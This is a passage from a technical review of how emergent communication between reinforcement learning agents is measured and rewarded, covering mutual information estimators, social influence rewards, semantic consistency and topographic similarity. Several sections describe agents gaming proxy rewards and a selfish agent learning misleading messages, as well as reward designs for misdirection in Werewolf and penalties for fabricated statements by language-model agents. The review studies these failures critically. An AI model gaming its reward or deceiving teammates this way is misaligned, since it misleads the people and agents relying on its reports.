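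This remedy works because it brings the task reward back in by sorting episodes by return. But performance fell when either α or β was too large or too small, and Li, Tang and colleagues offer no proof that the method converges. They suggest communication as a future application, but sorting by return might then penalise a sound code whenever a team fails for another reason, such as a listener that interprets the message correctly but walks too slowly.

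Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022), in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Their agents exchange provisional actions and revise them before acting. One version of the training rule only strengthens the dependence between teammates' choices. The other strengthens it after better-than-expected results and weakens it after worse ones, which suits teams that may contain an unreliable member.

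### The estimator as a second target

Eccles and colleagues could compute mutual information almost exactly because their speakers had at most 20 symbols. With continuous messages or camera images, researchers can't tabulate the joint probabilities, so they train a neural network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs of values from randomly shuffled ones. The better it can do this, the more information the variables share. But the agents then train on the critic's estimate, which they can raise without raising the mutual information itself.

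MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, uses a lower bound:

I(X; Y) ≥ E_real[T(x, y)] − log E_shuffled[e^T(x, y)]

where T is the critic's score for a pair. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) traces MINE's large variance to the second term. A few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of an exponential, and a sample may contain none of them. Clipping the scores reduces the variance but adds bias.

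McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider the extreme case in which a critic outputs F for every real pair in a sample and 0 for every shuffled pair. The estimate is then F, however large F is. A flexible critic can approach this by memorising the pairs, even when the variables are unrelated. Scoring the critic on fresh episodes would expose the problem, but a training loop that reuses the same data may not.

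They also prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose an estimator guarantees, with 99% confidence and for any distribution, that the true information is at least as high as its output. With N samples, where N is at least 50, that output will almost always be below 2 ln N + 5 nats. The limit doesn't matter when a message is one of four symbols, because the information can't exceed 1.39 nats. But guaranteeing that a continuous message carries at least 100 bits would take roughly 100 trillion samples. They also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. The theorem rules out only guarantees that make no assumptions about the data, so estimates can still be accurate in practice.

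InfoNCE, the other common lower bound, replaces the unstable term with a multiple-choice test. The critic sees one value of x and K candidates for y, of which one is the real partner, and the estimate is the average of

log [ e^T(x, y) / ( (1/K) Σ e^T(x, y_j) ) ]

It can't exceed log K, so a batch of 128 can never show more than 7 bits. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that it also falls short below that ceiling. The four-box game shows by how much. A perfect code carries 2 bits, but with four candidates, each of the three decoys has a one-in-four chance of being the same symbol as the real partner. Even an ideal critic must then guess, and the estimate is 1.32 bits. With 64 candidates it is 1.97. (Ryu and colleagues give a general formula for the highest possible estimate, which allows only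 1.19 bits with four candidates. The four-box code exceeds that, so the formula can't be right as stated, although their conclusion that InfoNCE always falls short still holds.)

Methods that lower mutual information, as PMIC does for bad episodes, need an upper bound instead. CLUB, the Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound, trains a network q to predict one variable from the other and computes

E_real[log q(y | x)] − E_shuffled[log q(y | x)]

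CLUB is an upper bound on mutual information only if q predicts well. If q makes the same prediction for every x, the two terms cancel and the estimate is zero, however much mutual information there is. Agents trained to minimise CLUB could therefore succeed by becoming hard for q to predict. The estimate can also explode if q becomes overconfident. *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) keeps the predicted variance between about 0.002 and 7.4 to prevent this.

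The formula that Li, Tang and colleagues print for MINE, the estimate in PMIC's reward, is a different one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its value is never above zero, so it is a lower bound on mutual information only because mutual information can't be negative. It doesn't measure mutual information in bits, but it can still rank familiar patterns above unfamiliar ones, which may be all that PMIC needs.

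Newer estimators are still unreliable in some conditions. Foresti and colleagues compared three families on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. Critic-based methods worked with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but failed when it was high. For pairs of single numbers with true mutual information between 0 and 10, InfoNCE's average error was still about 1.1 with 10,000 samples, and MINE's was about 1.4. Methods based on diffusion models worked better at high values but tended to overestimate when data were scarce. Simple nearest-neighbour methods outperformed critic-based ones in low dimensions.

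### What happens when training raises the estimate

In an image recognition experiment in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) split handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained one network to encode each half. They built the networks to be invertible for any setting of their parameters, so no information could be lost and the true mutual information between the two codes stayed constant. The estimates still rose throughout training on MINE-like bounds and InfoNCE, so the entire increase came from a change in the gap between the estimated and true values.

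In this case the error was useful, because a simple classifier got better at reading the digit from the code as the estimates rose. But Tschannen and colleagues also trained an invertible network to make the digit as hard as possible for the classifier to read. Its codes kept all the information in the image, yet the classifier did worse on them than on raw pixels. Looser bounds sometimes gave better codes than tighter ones. Similarly, Ryu and colleagues later found that their correction to InfoNCE made the estimates much more accurate but didn't improve performance on the tasks that used the codes.

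A speaker could raise its score in the same way, by making its messages easier for the critic to match rather than more informative. This might also help the listener, since it is a neural network too and the same messages may be easier for it to decode, or it might help only the critic. A better estimator can't show which has happened, because neither the estimate nor the true mutual information measures whether the listener can use the message.

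The choice of pairs also matters. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025), an InfoNCE loss aligned different agents' messages so closely that they were nearly identical at each step, although the agents saw and did different things. Communication still improved coordination there, but identical messages would be a failure in a task where each agent has to report something that only it can see.

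### Objectives in current use

Recent systems differ mainly in what their messages are trained to be informative about. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict each sender's own action from its message, which maximises a lower bound on speaker consistency. Their agents outperformed several baselines in versions of StarCraft and football. But Lowe and colleagues found that speaker consistency was just as high when messages never arrived. This system is protected from that problem because its messages are also trained directly through the receivers' policies, so task reward shapes their content.

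Pina and colleagues train messages to predict the sender's next observation. They justify this by noting that the conditional mutual information between the message and that observation, given the current one, can't be negative. This is also true of random messages, so it doesn't show that the messages help. If a message depends only on the current observation, the conditional information is zero, because someone who already has the observation learns nothing from a summary of it. The loss may still make messages richer, but agents could easily satisfy it by sending a lasting, useless feature such as the colour of a lamp.

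*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) applies PMIC's idea to messages. It adds a bonus for mutual information between a message and the receiver's action when the link is working, and a penalty for it when the link isn't. In a pursuit game with unrestricted communication, the average reward was 70 with neither term, 81 with the bonus alone, 121 with the penalty alone and 135 with both. The standard deviations, between 66 and 90, are all larger than the 65-point improvement from using both terms.

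It is also unclear why the penalty helped so much. In the paper's formal model, a message on a failed link reaches the receiver as zero, so any connection between the original message and the receiver's action must come from something else, such as something both agents saw. The penalty may discourage agents from reacting alike, rather than from trusting bad messages. The method also sorts messages by whether the link works, not by whether they help, so a clear report of the wrong thing still earns the bonus.

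The most direct answer to the problem of irrelevant detail is to reward only information about the correct answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, do this for teams of language models. Each training task has a table that rates four options on five attributes, and the team must find the option with the highest total. Every agent sees only part of the table. A program works out the exact probability of each option given what an agent knows, and the team's surprisal is

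Φ = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

added up over the agents. The reward for sharing a rating is the drop in Φ that it causes among the listeners. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two of them, it is worth 2 bits. Repeating something that everyone knows is worth nothing. Under the same rule, a four-box speaker would earn 2 bits for the location of the prize and none for the colour of the light.

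An agent could still game this reward by inventing a rating that happens to favour the correct option, so a statement earns credit only if it is true and the speaker has evidence for it. Every statement incurs a small penalty, and fabrications incur an additional one. Agents receive separate rewards for asking for missing ratings and for using the ones they receive.

As another safeguard, Chen and colleagues don't penalise honest agents when a true rating temporarily makes the correct option look worse. Taken by itself, this rule favours sharing misleading facts first. Suppose one rating raises the correct option's surprisal from 2 bits to 3, and the next lowers it to 1. The net gain is 1 bit, but if the first message isn't penalised and the second is rewarded in full, the agents receive a reward of 2.

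The researchers trained three small models this way and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks, each scored out of 100. The totals were:

| Model | Before training | Trained on the team's final result | Trained on information rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

This is good evidence that the training carries over, because the test tasks have their own scores and don't use the information reward. The results don't isolate the value of rewarding messages, since the agents in the last column also earned rewards for their private choices and arithmetic. Behaviour changed modestly. Across three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, while the share in which they withheld information stayed at about 18.6%.

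The method also requires a known answer and a way to translate each message into facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need some other way to value information. The method is also harder to apply to agents that invent their own symbols, because a program can't credit a symbol with informing anyone until the symbol's meaning is known.

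## Training agents to maximise causal influence

A speaker rewarded for informative messages can fill the channel with reports that the listener doesn't use. Jaques and colleagues instead use a social influence reward, which rewards the speaker for the effect its messages have on the listener. They argue that this reward is hard to game because a listener trained only on task reward can ignore messages that don't help it.

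### The social influence reward

At each step, an agent receives

r = αe + βc

where e is its task reward, c is its influence on the other agents, and α and β are weights. The influence of a message comes from a counterfactual question: how would the listener have acted if the speaker had sent something else? As with CIC, everything except the message stays fixed. In situation s, the listener takes action a with probability p(a | m, s) after message m. Averaging this over all the messages the speaker might have sent, weighted by how likely each one was, gives p(a | s), the listener's behaviour if it didn't know which message had been sent. The influence of m is the KL divergence between the two,

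c(m) = Σ p(a | m, s) log [ p(a | m, s) / p(a | s) ]

added up over all listeners.

Suppose a speaker sends X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, and the listener opens box 1 with probability 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y. The listener's average probability of opening box 1 is 0.74. Sending X raises this to 0.9 and earns the speaker 0.12 bits, while sending Y lowers it to 0.1 and earns 1.32 bits. The rare symbol earns about eleven times as much because the average is already close to the listener's response to the common one.

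Averaged over the speaker's choices, the reward is 0.36 bits, which is exactly the mutual information between message and action in that situation:

Σ p(m | s) · c(m) = I(M; A | s)

This is also the formula for CIC. For agents trained on influence, a high CIC therefore shows only that the training worked.

### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two five-agent games where each agent earns a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and agents can't harvest while they clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so greedy harvesting destroys the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short term by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

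The agents in the first experiment had no message channel and could influence each other only through their actions. In one Cleanup run, the single agent with the influence reward moved only when it was chasing an apple. A neighbour could therefore infer from its movement that apples had appeared out of view.

The second experiment added a communication channel. Each agent's network had one output for actions, trained on task reward alone, and another for messages, trained on αe + βc, a weighted sum of task reward (e) and influence reward (c). The comparison agents had the same network, but both outputs trained on task reward alone. The agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples for most of training in both games.

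In the best Cleanup setting, α was 0, so the message output received no task reward. In the best Harvest setting, α was 1. Jaques and colleagues take the Cleanup result to suggest that influence alone can be enough to train a communication policy. But the listeners were still trained on task reward, and the setting was chosen by a random search that varied many things at once rather than by a controlled comparison.

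The third experiment, discussed below, estimated influence with a learned model. The final collective rewards were:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model | 392 | 588 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |

All three influence rewards beat standard training, but the agents with a message channel did worse in both games than those that influenced each other through actions.

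It is also unclear how much of the gain in the second experiment came through the messages. The message and action outputs share most of the network, so training the messages may also improve the features the agent uses to act. In the third experiment, training agents to predict each other's actions raised collective reward even without an influence bonus.

Collective reward was a flawed measure of cooperation in Harvest. If one agent fails to learn, the total goes up because fewer agents are stripping the trees. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs. They also multiplied the total by a measure of how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still scored higher.

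### Evidence from the messages

Agents trained to maximise influence had higher speaker consistency than the comparison agents. Instantaneous coordination between messages and listeners' actions was also high, but only when Jaques and colleagues restricted the analysis to steps with at least average influence. Influence was above average in fewer than 10% of steps. The researchers conclude that listeners pay attention to messages only when it benefits them.

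That may be right, since pooling all steps can hide rare communication. Suppose a listener follows one of two equally common messages in 10% of steps and picks between two actions at random in the rest. The mutual information is 1 bit in the steps where it listens but only 0.007 bits over all steps. However, selecting the influential steps produces much of the result by itself. A step counts as influential only if the message changed the listener's action probabilities, so messages and actions are bound to be related in those steps.

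These scores are also not independent of the reward, since instantaneous coordination is the same calculation as influence, except that it pools all situations. Speaker consistency is less closely related to the reward, but Lowe and colleagues found it in agents whose messages never arrived.

Across 100 combinations of hyperparameters and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more task reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers take this as evidence that the messages contained useful information. But the combinations also differed in how well the agents learned, and agents that learned well could have both responded more to messages and earned more reward. Replacing the messages of trained agents with unrelated ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

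### Whether a free listener prevents gaming

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent can influence others through its actions without cooperating. In a small test game, an agent given the influence reward freed a partner from a box in 88% of runs, while an agent trained on task reward never did. In a game where an agent could lock its partner in, doing so would also change the partner's behaviour.

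They argue that messages are different because nothing compels a listener to act on them, and the listener's action policy is trained only on task reward. The listener should therefore change its plans only if a message helps it earn more reward, so a speaker can gain influence only by being useful. They add that this may depend on repeated interaction, in which a speaker that sends unreliable messages loses its influence over time. A speaker might benefit from lying in one-shot encounters.

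Protocols C and D violate the argument's assumption that following a useless message lowers the listener's reward. The listener wins a quarter of its games when it follows symbols that are random or that name the colour of the light, and it would win just as many if it ignored them. Task reward therefore doesn't train it to stop following them, however often the game is repeated. The usual bonus for random behaviour might slowly weaken this habit, but that effect doesn't depend on whether the messages are useful.

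The influence reward can even turn a good code into a bad one. Suppose the listener obeys every symbol, and the speaker names the right box with some probability and spreads its errors evenly:

| Speaker names the right box | Influence reward (bits) | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 90% |
| 70% | 1.36 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.79 | 50% |
| 25% | 2.00 | 25% |

If the listener always obeys the speaker's symbol, the influence reward equals the symbol's entropy, so it is highest when the speaker chooses at random. The listener has no reason to stop obeying as accuracy falls, because even 26% accuracy is better than guessing. The influence reward is then the same as the exploration bonus for random messages, which makes it harder for agents to escape a babbling equilibrium.

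Rewarding the speaker for the task as well limits the damage. If each bit of influence is worth a tenth of a prize, the speaker maximises its total reward by naming the right box 99.7% of the time. If each bit is worth a whole prize, that figure falls to 40%.

The reward favours randomness because it weights the alternative messages by the speaker's own policy. Weighting them equally removes this bias, but then protocols A, C and D all earn 2 bits, so the speaker has no incentive to learn where the prize is.

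Listeners are better protected from bad messages when they can do well without them. If the prize is in box 1 seven times out of ten, a listener that follows random symbols wins 25% of its games, while one that always opens box 1 wins 70%. A listener trained on task reward will therefore learn to ignore a random speaker. But it still benefits from obeying a speaker that is right more than 70% of the time. A speaker trained on influence alone could fall from perfect accuracy to just above that level and still be obeyed, though its messages would then add almost nothing to the listener's win rate. The free-listener argument therefore gives some assurance that messages won't do lasting harm to a listener that keeps learning, but it doesn't show that the messages will be useful.

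### Two tasks where the reward didn't help

Eccles and colleagues tested the influence reward on the two tasks they used to test their own losses. In the digit task, none of 50 runs was good, the same result as with no bonus. The speaker never gained any influence over the listener. In Treasure Hunt, the reward produced no significant improvement either, even though the listener calculated the influence from its own policy, so the speaker didn't have to estimate it.

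Their explanation for the digit task is that, for a fixed listener, the most influential speaker policy doesn't depend on what the speaker sees. In the table above, for example, the speaker maximises its influence by picking symbols at random, wherever the prize is. The reward also can't start communication if the listener ignores every symbol, because every symbol then earns zero. Eccles and colleagues' signalling loss doesn't depend on the listener, so it avoids this problem.

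Cleanup and Harvest may suit the influence reward better than the digit task does because their speakers also act, whereas the digit-task speaker only sends a symbol. An agent's messages and actions depend on shared features, so even untrained messages probably reveal something about its next move. If that information helps a listener, the listener has an incentive to start using the messages, and the influence reward can strengthen this response. Training the Cleanup agents with separate networks for acting and speaking would test this conjecture.

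### Speakers that gain from misleading

In the four-box game, the digit task and Treasure Hunt, both agents receive the same reward, so a speaker gains nothing from a listener's mistakes. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case where a speaker can benefit from them. They trained a cooperative team to communicate, froze its policies and replaced one member with an agent trained only on its own reward, with no bonus for influence or deception.

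In two tasks, six agents earned rewards for being the first to enter a cell of a grid, either anywhere on the map or only in its right-hand half. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same cell. The average returns were:

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish agent, unable to send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent, sending messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
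| Selfish agent, after the team trained again | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Team, before the selfish agent joined | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team, receiving the selfish agent's messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Team, after training again | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

The selfish agent's return more than doubled in every task when it could send messages. The researchers trained a network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. The reconstructions roughly matched what cooperative agents had seen, but those from the selfish agent's messages gave a false picture of which cells it had covered. When the agents weren't competing for the same cells, the selfish agent's messages made no difference to any agent's return.

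These messages had a large causal effect on the team, so they would have scored highly on a measure of influence. A frozen listener isn't free in Jaques and colleagues' sense, because it can't learn to ignore a message that hurts it. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in another pursuit task. Learned harmful messages cut a trained team's return by 33% to 40%, while random noise had little effect.

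Once Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team train again, it recovered more than 90% of its original return in every task. The selfish agent's average return fell below what it got when it couldn't send messages. This supports the free-listener argument in cases where bad messages harm listeners and listeners keep learning. But Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so their results don't show what would happen if the selfish agent could also keep changing its messages.

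Some training objectives are designed to reward misdirection. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes an influence reward that a model playing a wolf in the game Werewolf earns by turning suspicion on innocent players.

### When agents have to estimate their influence

Computing influence exactly requires access to the listener's policy. In their third experiment, Jaques and colleagues instead gave each agent a network that learned to predict the others' next actions. The agent used this network to estimate how the others would have responded if it had acted differently, and computed its own influence reward from that estimate.

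These predictions are less reliable for agents that are out of sight, so an agent was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, but defend it by noting that people also seek company. They cite an earlier project in which agents that maximised the mutual information between their own actions and a video-game player's future state tended to stay near the player.

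The final scores are consistent with this side effect. Of the three influence rewards, the one that used the learned model scored best in Cleanup and worst in Harvest, where agents need to spread out to avoid exhausting the apples. The three versions also differed in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Rewarding agents for influence can lead to worse performance than giving no such reward if the reward relies on an inaccurate model of the environment. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for changing its teammates' future states, such as their positions, over the next few steps. The method predicts these states with a learned model of the environment. On one StarCraft map, teams trained with this reward won 95.6% of their battles, compared with 90.5% for teams trained without it. When the researchers added heavy noise to the model, the win rate of teams trained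 with the reward fell to 82.4%.

Predicting further ahead creates the same problem, because prediction errors build up. Averaged over three maps, the win rate was 82.5% when the model predicted one step ahead, 88.8% with three steps and 68.2% with ten, compared with 75.6% without the bonus. At ten steps, the model's predictions no longer separated actions with large effects from actions with small ones. A longer horizon can capture influence that takes time to appear, but it may also reward agents for the model's errors.

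### When influence rewards help

Most recent studies reward agents for influencing others through their actions, so they are only indirect evidence about messages. They generally accept that influence can be harmful. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the original reward ignores whether an effect benefits either agent. Yu and colleagues give the example of a predator that forces a teammate off its route, letting the prey escape.

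Rewarding agents for influencing each other often improves results, even without a check that the influence helps. Yu and colleagues compared Jaques and colleagues' influence reward with plain training on three small tasks, using five random seeds for each. With the reward, average return rose from 34.1 to 42.9 in a pursuit game and from −2.3 to −1.3 in a game with both cooperation and competition. In a navigation task, it rose from −24.5 to −23.9, which was within the variation between seeds.

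Their own method also multiplies the influence bonus by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team does better than expected on the task. In the pursuit game, the average return was 34.1 with no bonus, 47.3 with their influence bonus and 57.6 with the gate as well, so the bonus alone accounted for more than half of the gain. In such games, most ways of strongly affecting a teammate may happen to be useful, which isn't true when agents affect each other through symbols with arbitrary meanings.

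The gate compares each outcome with what the team has come to expect. In the four-box game, it would be 0.5 for both protocol A and protocol D once the team could predict its own results, because neither wins nor losses would be surprising. It would still encourage the speaker to improve, because if the speaker in protocol D tried naming the right box instead of the colour, the team would win unexpectedly and the gate would rise.

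*PIMAEX* (2025) links influence to the task more directly, with a term that multiplies an agent's influence by the reward of the agent it influenced. With all messages weighted equally, this term would average 2 bits for protocol A and 0.5 for protocol D. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead concentrates the agents' influence on key parts of the environment's state. This requires a way to identify those parts, which for a message channel is close to knowing in advance what the messages should be about.

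*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where influence rewards help. Agents cook and serve soup in a shared kitchen, and an agent receives a bonus if its action makes a teammate more likely to take, within four steps, the action expected to change the shared state most. In a three-agent layout that favours passing items down a line, the average return over 12 seeds was 155.5 with this bonus and 105.1 without it. Agents trained without the bonus had struggled to discover the passing strategy, because handing over an onion brings no reward until much later.

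They also tried giving agents a bonus for each handoff, the visible sign of cooperation, but the average return fell to 48.0, lower than with no bonus. In some runs the agents passed items back and forth to collect the bonus, while in others they largely ignored it.

The benefit of the influence bonus depended on the layout. In three of the six three-agent kitchens, agents trained by ordinary self-play, without the bonus, had the highest average return of all the methods tested. Sheng and Paleja kept the bonus small so that it could guide the agents while deliveries were rare but would have little effect once deliveries became frequent.

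Keeping the bonus small is also the simplest protection against gaming. Yu and colleagues prove that an influence bonus can't change which policy is best if the most it can add is smaller than the gap in task reward between the best policy and every other. That condition fails when agents can act at random, because a tiny change to the best policy barely lowers the task reward. A weaker guarantee still holds. If the bonus can add at most B, the policy that maximises the combined reward earns at most B less task reward than the best policy. With the settings for their three small tasks, their formula gives a B of 25, which is more than the 23.5 points that their full method gained in the pursuit game.

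## Measures of meaning, agreement and efficiency

Task reward, which has so far served as the check on every other score, is itself a proxy for communication quality. Agents can earn full reward with messages that have no consistent meaning, or that the speaker and listener would interpret in opposite ways.

### Winning with arbitrary messages

Many experiments use a discrimination game, in which the speaker describes a target, such as a picture, and the listener picks it out from several candidates. In a reconstruction game, the listener must instead reproduce the target from the message alone, and its loss is the squared distance between its output and the target.

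Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, compared what the two games reward. Speakers usually have fewer messages than inputs, so each message stands for a group of inputs. A protocol is semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are more alike, on average, than inputs picked at random:

average over m of Var[X | m] < Var[X]

In their counterexample, the inputs are the integers from −6 to 6, excluding zero, and the speaker has six messages. It sends message 1 for both 1 and −1, message 2 for both 2 and −2, and so on. The variance among inputs that share a message averages 15.17, the same as the variance of the whole set, so the protocol is not semantically consistent. Yet a listener choosing between the target and one random distractor wins 11 games out of 12, and no protocol with six messages does better.

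A listener who knows the code can rule out every candidate that the speaker would have described with a different message, so it has to guess only among the rest. Its success depends on how often a distractor shares the target's message. With one distractor, the best speaker minimises Σ P(m)², where P(m) is the probability of message m. This sum is lowest when all messages are equally common, whatever they stand for. In the example, any of the 7,484,400 ways to assign two numbers to each message is optimal.

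In the reconstruction game, the listener's best output is the average of the inputs that share a message, so its expected loss is the variance within messages. Pairing each number with its opposite gives a loss of 15.17, while pairing neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4) gives 0.25. Every optimal protocol is therefore semantically consistent if the speaker can produce at least one consistent protocol and the listener is unrestricted.

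The definition depends heavily on the choice of distance. For example, a person might well say that message 3 in the counterexample means "three away from zero". The definition is also easy to satisfy, since only one pairing in 10,395 fails it. The proof shows that a discrimination game permits inconsistent messages, not that it usually produces them.

For their experiments, Ben Zion and colleagues therefore compared each trained protocol with a random one that had the same number of inputs behind each message. They measured accuracy with 41 candidates:

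| Images | Trained on | Accuracy | Variance within messages, compared with random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured shapes | reconstruction | 32% | 48% lower |
| Coloured shapes | discrimination | 62% | 18% lower |
| Handwritten digits | reconstruction | 88% | 64% lower |
| Handwritten digits | discrimination | 79% | 31% lower |

On the shapes, choosing the more accurate system would mean choosing the one with less consistent messages. The discrimination-trained agents still scored better than random on consistency.

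The choice of distractors also affects what the messages convey. If the distractors always belong to a different class from the target, such as a different digit, training encourages the speaker to name the class. If they always belong to the same class as the target, training encourages the speaker to send different messages for members of that class, and the messages may stop revealing the class.

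### Success with opposite interpretations

Semantic consistency concerns one speaker's code. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents that succeed together also interpret signals in the same way. In their game, a light is red or green, and a switch must be open for one colour and closed for the other. The speaker sees only the light, and the listener controls only the switch. Agents play both roles. Both players learn whether they succeeded, but neither knows which position goes with which colour.

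The researchers called the speaker's intent "met" if the speaker, on receiving its own signal, would have done what the listener did. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds of training, and then let the agents play with new partners for another 10,000:

| Population in training | Reward | Intent met | Reward after 100 rounds with new partners | Reward after 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
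| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all pairs play | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two never play each other | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The average of 0.49 mostly reflects two opposite outcomes. In about 40% of the two-agent runs the intent was almost always met, and in another 40% it was almost never met. Each agent keeps one record of what signals mean when it sends them and another for when it receives them. Each has to learn the other's code, but nothing makes the two codes the same.

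A third agent changes this because it has to understand both of the others with a single set of interpretations, so they need to speak alike. The same holds for every pair, so all three end up with one code. If agents 1 and 2 never play each other, agent 3 can speak differently from both. Four agents had the same problem when they were split into two groups and played only with members of the other group.

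Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents and that every pair must interact. The second condition seems stricter than necessary. By the same reasoning, five agents in a ring, each playing only with its two neighbours, would also need a single code, because they can't be split into two groups in which each agent plays only with members of the other group.

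"Misunderstanding" may be too strong, since the listener still learns what it needs from every signal. The mismatch does harm when an agent uses its own interpretation to infer something else. For example, if it assumes that its partner reads signals as it does, it will get the wiring of the switch backwards. The mismatch also does harm when a new partner arrives, although the slow recovery in the table is partly due to the learning rule. The agents stop exploring after 5,000 rounds and choose by accumulated reward, so old habits are hard to change.

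### Agreement on almost nothing

If success doesn't guarantee agreement, researchers might train agents to agree. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, show what can go wrong. Two agents look at the same photograph through different vision networks and describe it in five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. There is no task reward. The speaker proposes a sequence, the listener produces its own, and the listener accepts the proposal with probability

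min(1, p(what it sees | proposal) / p(what it sees | its own sequence))

The listener then trains on the sequence it kept. In one comparison condition, it accepted every proposal, so each agent learned to imitate the other.

To measure agreement, the researchers took every pair of photographs, computed how much each agent's two sequences differed, and correlated the results for the two agents. They also tested whether one agent could match the other's sequences to photographs, with ten candidates each time:

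| | Selective acceptance | Every proposal accepted | Random acceptance at the same rate | No acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Photograph found from sequence | 62% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Sequence found from photograph | 88% | 53% | 48% | 27% |

Agents that accepted everything reached nearly as high a level of agreement as those that accepted selectively, but they used an average of only 3.5 distinct sequences for 5,000 photographs, compared with 91. Their sequences could therefore convey at most about 1.8 bits per photograph, compared with 6.5 under selective acceptance.

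Ochiai and colleagues excluded one random seed from all results because the agents that accepted everything had collapsed to a single repeated token, so the published averages leave out the worst case. Such agents agree perfectly about every photograph, and the correlation is undefined for them because all their sequences are identical. Reporting the number of distinct messages next to any agreement score would reveal both partial and total collapse.

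### Topographic similarity

Ochiai and colleagues also correlated the differences between an agent's sequences with the visual differences between the photographs. This score was 0.13 with selective acceptance and 0.09 when agents accepted everything. The gap was smaller than the variation between seeds, so the score largely did not reveal the collapse.

*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) calls topographic similarity the most popular metric for compositionality, the property that the meaning of a message is built from the meanings of its parts. For every pair of inputs, an evaluator measures the distance between the inputs and the distance between their messages, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Some papers, including *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel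 Input* (2018), use the similarity of the inputs instead of their distance, which reverses the sign of the correlation.

For example, suppose a speaker describes four objects with two symbols each. Distance is the number of attributes or symbols that differ.

| Code | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Information (bits) | Topographic similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
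| Compositional | AA | AB | BA | BB | 2 | 1 |
| Irregular | AA | AB | BB | BA | 2 | −0.5 |
| Colour only | AA | AA | BB | BB | 1 | 0.5 |

The irregular code identifies every object but has lower topographic similarity than a code that omits shape. A training bonus for topographic similarity could therefore push a speaker to discard information that the listener needs. The compositional code still has the highest score, so maximising the bonus would also maximise the task reward. There seems to be no published experiment that trains agents directly on this metric, so it is unknown how often they would get stuck with something like the colour-only code.

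Random codes provide a baseline for the score. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (2021) reports that random one-to-one codes with two symbols from an alphabet of five score at most 0.2 on average. This baseline is probably above zero because each object is compared with itself as well as with the others, and both distances in a self-comparison are zero. Random codes average about 0.16 when self-comparisons are included and exactly zero when they are left out. Two papers that differ on this detail will report different scores for the same code.

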